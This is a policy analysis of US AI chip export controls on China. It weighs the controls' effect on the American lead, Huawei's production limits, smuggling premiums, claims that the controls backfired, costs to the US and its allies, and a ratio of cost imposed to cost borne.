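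Alexander uses these numbers mainly to defend safety rules. He estimates that the rules American states have adopted or considered, plus likely next steps such as outside audits, would add 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training a model. By his conversion, a 2 percent increase would shorten the lead by three to six days. Letting Nvidia sell advanced chips freely to China could cut the American advantage from tenfold to about twofold, according to the IFP estimate he cites. That would shorten the lead by eight to 17 months.

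The comparison has two weaknesses. The IFP figures describe the computing that each country adds in a year, but the lead depends partly on the computing each country already has. Also, a rule that delayed every release by months would cost much more than 2 percent of a training budget. But even if Alexander has underestimated the burden of safety rules by a factor of ten, they would shorten the United States' lead by one or two months.

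Alexander's figures are also a reply to part of Abiri's argument. Abiri shows why a government shouldn't give up safety rules for a few months' advantage, but a government can keep the rules and lengthen its lead by tightening chip controls. It could even use the extra time to follow the rules. Alexander says some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, who warn that the rules would lose America the race, also support selling chips to China. By his figures, a single year of those sales could shorten the lead by more than all the safety rules he considers.

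## How the rival adapts, and what the controls cost those who impose them

Selling advanced chips to China would shorten the American lead, but withholding them gives Chinese companies a reason to learn to do without them. On 2 December 2026 Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and rented computing to Chinese suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and was considering moving as much as half of its Nvidia budget, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. The three companies will get less computing for their money, which is the purpose of the controls, but the money they move will go to the Chinese chipmakers that Washington has spent four years trying to hold back.

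The cost that a control imposes can shrink over time as Chinese chipmakers expand, AI developers write software that needs fewer chips, and smugglers find better methods. The money developers lose can also become an investment if it pays for Chinese factories.

### How the premium protects Chinese chipmakers

A tariff makes foreign goods dearer, so domestic producers can sell more and charge more. The premium on smuggled chips works in the same way. Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the processing power of an H100, and Epoch AI assumes that it costs around $20,000. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that Huawei has raised the price by 60 percent, citing a shortage of components. The table compares it with a smuggled B300, taking an eighth of the price of a server:

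| Chip | Price per chip | H100-equivalents | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled B300, late 2025 | $71,000 | 3.5 | $20,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, assumed price | $20,000 | 0.5 | $40,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, if the 60 percent comes on top | $32,000 | 0.5 | $64,000 |
| Smuggled B300, December 2026 | $375,000 | 3.5 | $107,000 |

Huawei's chip would have been a poor buy compared with smuggled Nvidia chips at their late-2025 prices. A year later it was the cheaper way to get computing power, even after a large price increase. Huawei's actual advantage was somewhat smaller than this comparison implies, because the B300 prices include the rest of the server and Nvidia's software is much better. Still, the higher the smugglers' premium, the more Huawei can charge before its customers go back to smuggled chips.

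Huawei expects to earn about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Shares in the Tencent-backed chipmaker Enflame rose 20 percent after a Reuters report, according to Mint's *China’s AI race*.

A loss to Chinese AI developers is therefore not always an equal loss to China. In the earlier invented example, a chip made at home cost 3 instead of 1, so the developer loses 2 on each chip. If 0.5 of the price is the chipmaker's profit, the country loses only 1.5, and the chipmaker has money for its next factory. The premium that smugglers collect pays for brokers and false paperwork, which do nothing for Chinese chipmaking.

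### What Huawei can make

Chinese companies can move their budgets only if somebody has chips to sell them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, with the combined computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips with the computing power of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output comes to less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power.

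High-bandwidth memory limits Huawei more than anything else. Before the American ban of December 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of it in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production depends heavily on where the memory comes from:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese firms can make |
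| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

A third of the chips thus contain foreign memory, and only about one in six contains high-bandwidth memory made in China. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That would take half of what Huawei can make in 2026.

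Export controls prevent SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that fabricates most of Huawei's new chips, from buying the most advanced printing machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC has to expose each layer several times with older machines, which is slow and produces more faulty chips. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next generation. The Asia Society, a New York institution, cites estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent and yields about a third as many good chips.

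Analysts disagree about how much SMIC is holding Huawei back. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, while Huawei's AI chips needed at most 20,000. But Huawei's phone chips and other designers' AI chips use the same production lines. Tom's Hardware reports that one of those designers, Cambricon, was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026 and would have to compete with Huawei for wafers.

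A start-up that Huawei supports has built a prototype of an advanced Chinese version of the older type of printing machine. Analysts cited by 田 in *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」？*, a Taiwanese article, think it will take several more years to match ASML's production models. In the same article, Xu Zhijun of Huawei admits that Chinese demand far exceeds supply. The November rule has made matters worse for other Chinese designers. Reuters reported that TSMC has suspended some of their orders for advanced chips and is steering them towards much older processes.

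Half of Tencent's Nvidia budget is at least 15 billion yuan, or roughly $2 billion. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, moving that money from Nvidia to Huawei would cut the processing power it buys by a factor of 3.4. Tencent may not manage to spend it all. Reuters's sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and Alibaba's chief executive has said the company may lower its data-centre capacity target.

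### Better software and better smuggling

Developers can respond to a chip shortage by getting more work out of each chip. Chatham House attributes DeepSeek's success to better memory management and the use of synthetic data, which is training data generated by other models. DeepSeek's V4 model of April 2026 has up to a trillion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them at each step, so it needs much less computing to answer a request.

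Such gains reduce the cost the controls impose. If a Chinese developer learns to do a job with half as many chips, it can pay twice as much for each one and spend no more than before. But when the developer publishes the method, American companies can use it too, and they have more chips. The relative gap may then stay the same even though Chinese developers can do more.

Software written for Huawei's chips helps China more with inference than with training. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers failed to complete a training run. DeepSeek worked with Huawei before releasing V4, and Huawei's full range of large systems could run the model on the first day. Nvidia and AMD did not get the same early access. Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which developers find faults in Huawei's software, Huawei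 fixes them, and more developers switch. So far developers have switched mostly for inference, and leading Chinese developers still largely train on Nvidia chips.

Adaptation hasn't yet made up for the loss of rented computing. Reuters reported in late November that the Chinese developer Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot AI warned that losing its overseas computing could stretch the time between major releases from six months to more than a year. Both companies want Washington to relent, and Moonshot's warning is weaker evidence than Z.ai's missed schedule. Still, these are some of the most direct reports that the controls have caused delay.

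Smugglers have been learning to evade the controls for years. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* describes traders who attached extra chips to circuit boards in the hope that customs would miss them, labelled precision parts as scrap, and changed their companies' names from one quarter to the next. Some have since moved from finished chips to components. Smuggled memory is particularly valuable to Huawei, which can combine it with processors made in China. But Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory as Chinese firms could supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

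### Have the controls backfired?

Critics argue that the controls have created the competitor they were supposed to prevent. In CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, Sujai Shivakumar and colleagues point to Huawei's recovery after Washington cut it off from American technology in 2019. Five years later it was selling phones with advanced Chinese chips, and one model had 33 Chinese components and five foreign ones. CXMT, China's main memory maker, went from almost no share of the world market to 5 percent in about five years. ITIF, another Washington think tank, argues in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* that the controls gave Chinese companies a stronger incentive to replace American suppliers and a larger market to sell to.

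The best statistical evidence for this view comes from an older rule, the 2007 US restriction on exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared the restricted goods with similar ones that the rule had just missed. Chinese firms that depended on the restricted goods raised their research spending by 49 percent and filed 41 percent more patents. The comparison makes it more likely that the rule caused these increases, because a general boom in Chinese research would have affected both groups. But a patent is not a working substitute, and advanced chips are much harder to copy than most of the goods the 2007 rule covered.

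FDD and the Asia Society reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. Beijing set up a national investment fund in 2014 and wrote chip self-sufficiency into its industrial plans a year later. FDD adds that China would not let itself depend on American chips even if Washington sold them freely, so the United States loses little influence by imposing the controls.

The national funds offer evidence for both sides. ITIF puts them at 139 billion yuan for 2014, 204 billion for 2019 and 344 billion for 2024. The first fund shows that the policy is older than the controls. But the third was 69 percent larger than the second, which was only 47 percent larger than the first, so the effort may have accelerated. Three funds are too few to settle the matter, especially as Washington was already restricting Huawei in 2019.

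Both sides have also misread Huawei's progress. ITIF cited the Ascend 910C as evidence that Huawei had moved production to China and was close to matching the H100. But a teardown found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea in the chip, so much of the apparent progress came from a leak in the controls. On the other side, in the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire treated 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, but Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. McGuire also expected Huawei's Ascend 960 in late 2027, and Huawei has since moved one version up to the first quarter of that year.

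The two arguments are compatible if one is about China's effort and the other about its results. China may be trying harder because of the controls and still have fewer and worse chips than it would have bought. The controls have backfired on computing power only if Chinese production has grown by more than the imports China lost.

A rough calculation suggests that this hasn't happened. McGuire says Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls. A fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 4.6 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei will make 0.88 million. Even if all of Huawei's output is due to the controls, it replaces less than a fifth of the lost imports. China's share of Nvidia's sales might have fallen anyway as American demand grew rapidly. But even at 9 percent, the share McGuire uses in a scenario with large H200 sales, the lost imports would be more than twice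 Huawei's output.

Huawei could come closer to replacing the chips China lost to the controls by 2030. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, it makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That would nearly replace the loss, at least if the loss is measured as a fifth of Nvidia's expected output two years earlier, or about 20 million. Washington would then have far less to withhold in a later crisis.

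Several kinds of data would help to decide the question:

- Huawei's output in 2027, after the foreign stockpiles run out, will give a better idea of what China can make alone. If it falls back towards the level that Chinese memory allows, the earlier growth depended on foreign parts.
- Chinese spending and production in controlled products could be compared with those in similar uncontrolled ones, as Liu and colleagues did for 2007.
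- Orders for Chinese chips in the months after Washington loosens a rule would indicate whether buyers turn to Huawei only when they have to. Beijing's own curbs on imports make this hard to read for the H20 and H200.
- The share of large training runs on Chinese chips would be a better sign of real substitution than sales, since a government can order companies to buy chips they barely use.

### What America and its partners pay

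Lost sales are the easiest cost to see. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion hit when Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, according to ITIF. The company had designed that chip for China, so it could not easily sell the stock elsewhere. But McGuire observes that Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand. As long as that is true, an H200 or B300 that doesn't go to China goes to another customer at about the same price. The cost of lost sales is therefore small in a boom and would grow if demand fell.

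Investors initially expected substantial losses. CEPA, a foreign-policy institute, reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found the controls had cut the market value of affected American firms by $130 billion, and that these firms' bank lending, profitability and employment also fell. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* called this the only prominent study to have measured the effect on the American industry. FDD replies that Nvidia, worth about $4 trillion in September 2025, was hardly suffering. That is weaker evidence than FDD suggests, because Nvidia might have been worth even more with access to the Chinese market.

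The more serious worry is that companies with lower revenue will do less research and eventually lose their technical lead. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looks for signs of this in the research spending, patents and earnings calls of 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries since 2017. It finds no substantial evidence of harm so far. In *Decoupling Risks*, a study for ITIF, Long (2025) expects considerable harm. In Long's model, American firms lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year after a complete break with China, which would leave them less to spend on research.

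These findings are compatible because CSIS examined the controls that existed, while Long modelled a complete break that no government has ordered. The AI boom could also have hidden a real loss in the CSIS data, since a company whose sales are rising fast can raise its research budget and still spend less than it would have with Chinese customers. To separate the effect of the controls from that of the boom, researchers would need to compare companies that relied heavily on China with similar companies that didn't. Patents also take years, so harm from the 2022 rules might not appear in patent data yet.

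Many companies share the compliance costs. Exporters must pay for the laboratory tests on H200s and for the customer checks under the November rule. Honest companies bear most of these costs, since a smuggler can lie on the form. The Asia Society complains that the system still relies on paper declarations that a smuggler can defeat by relabelling boxes in a rented warehouse.

Enforcement staff are cheap by comparison. Hiring 200 more inspectors at $250,000 each, including travel and equipment, would cost the government $50 million a year. At December's prices, Chinese buyers pay about $2.45 million more for a smuggled server than it costs in the United States, so the inspectors would cost about as much as the premium on 20 servers.

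Allies are a greater problem, because they have to give up sales for a policy made in Washington. In Long's model, firms in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan gain about $62 billion from America's break with China, while mainland Chinese firms gain only $9 billion. Washington asks its allies to forgo those gains when it asks them to impose the same controls. *Balancing the Ledger* found large gaps in allies' controls after the October 2023 rules. Japan required licences for 23 types of technology but did not single out China, and the Dutch controls covered only a few products. Chatham House says allies find it hard to plan when Washington keeps changing its policy.

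The November rule made it harder for Malaysia and Singapore to import advanced chips and caused their data centres to lose Chinese tenants. Such countries may look for suppliers that Washington doesn't control. Chatham House links American unpredictability to the growth of "sovereign AI", in which countries build their own systems. Huawei has been exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, but it has so many unfilled orders at home that it can send only small test quantities abroad. Losing these markets is mainly a future danger, which will grow if Chinese production grows.

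China has also retaliated. In 2023 it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips and began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. Intel abandoned a $5.4 billion purchase of an Israeli chipmaker after Chinese regulators failed to approve it.

### Cost imposed and cost borne

Let I be the cost that a control imposes on the rival in a year, and B the cost to the imposing country and its partners. The ratio I/B is the damage to the rival for each dollar the imposing side loses. A control passes the basic test of cost imposition if I is above zero, but it may still be a bad bargain.

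Suppose that a basic rule costs the rival $10 billion a year and the imposing side $1 billion. The government then extends the rule to weaker chips and more countries:

| Control | Cost imposed (I) | Cost borne (B) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | $10 billion | $1 billion | 10 |
| Extension alone | $2 billion | $3 billion | 0.7 |
| Both together | $12 billion | $4 billion | 3 |

The extension costs the side imposing it more than it costs the rival, so the basic rule would be better without it. A minister who looked only at the total would miss this, because the rival still loses three times as much overall. ITIF essentially argues that the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited sales to 120 countries including Israel and India, was an extension of this kind.

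A ratio above 1 may not be enough either, because the United States doesn't receive the money that China loses. If each dollar of Chinese cost is worth v dollars to the United States through the delay it causes, a control is worthwhile only when v × I exceeds B, which means the ratio must exceed 1/v. If v is 0.2, the ratio must be above 5, so the control fails the combined rule even though it easily passes the basic one. Adaptation makes the threshold harder to reach. If half of the $12 billion goes to Chinese chipmakers and ends up as useful factories, the lasting cost is only $6 billion and the ratio drops to 1.5.

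The ratio leaves out the value of what the rival obtains, which has to be weighed against the price it pays. By Epoch AI's figures, Chinese companies paid some $82,000 per H100-equivalent for the H20, compared with about $20,000 for a B300 in an American server. China therefore paid about four times as much for processing power, and Nvidia earned money from the sales. Judged by costs alone, selling weak chips at high prices would be an ideal policy, but the buyers also got the computing power, which is worth more for inference than these figures suggest.

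ITIF, which opposes most of the chip controls, supports those on chipmaking machines, saying that "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." There is a good case that controls on machines set China back more, relative to what they cost the countries imposing them, than controls on chips do. Manufacturers sell few of these machines, which are heavy and hard to install and maintain without the maker's help, so officials can monitor them more easily than chips. One missing machine also affects every chip that a factory would have made with it. However, the controls cost American and allied toolmakers sales to China, a large customer.

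### Whether the cost grows or fades

A control may set a rival back once but leave it advancing as fast as everyone else afterward, in which case its lag stays the same. The lag grows every year if the control also slows the rival's later progress, and shrinks if the rival finds a substitute.

Huawei's lag in years looks roughly steady, as it would after a single setback, but the gap in chip performance is widening. RAND put Huawei's chips about four years behind in 2025, and Epoch AI expects them to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Nvidia's best chip has about seven times the processing power of Huawei's in 2026, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach 17.5 in 2027. McGuire put the ratio at five in 2025 and forecast that it would rise to seventeen.

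Both measures can be right because chips are improving faster. If the leader's chips become m times as powerful each year, a rival that lags by L years has chips that are m<sup>L</sup> times less powerful. With a four-year lag, a factor of 7 means that chips improve by about 63 percent a year, and a factor of 17.5 means that they slightly more than double each year. The four-year lag matters to a developer that needs a fixed amount of computing, while the factor of 17.5 matters to one that has to compete with American companies for customers.

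The gap had been shrinking. Epoch AI found earlier that Chinese chips had gone from about a tenth of the speed of the best Western ones in 2018 to about a third, comparing Huawei's Ascend 910C with Nvidia's B200. But the 910C relied on processors made by TSMC, so Huawei narrowed the gap partly by using foreign factories that are now harder for it to use. Stockpiles also softened the controls. The 2024 memory ban did little immediate harm because Chinese firms had bought so much in advance, and they will feel its full effect only when the last foreign memory stacks are gone.

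After that, the controls on memory should gradually become less effective. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and that this ratio will fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, the amount of computing Nvidia gets from each gigabyte will rise from 2.7 times Huawei's to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios gives a total computing gap of about 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. If the gap kept halving every two years, Huawei would catch up in about 2041 using only Chinese memory.

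That date is little more than an extrapolation, and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, is much more ambitious. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, he says he leads more than 2,000 companies that aim to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient in chips by 2028. They could reach that goal with ordinary chips and still be far behind in AI chips. As Chinese memory makers expand, processors will account for more of the remaining gap, and closing it will depend on chip-printing machines that China can't yet buy or build.
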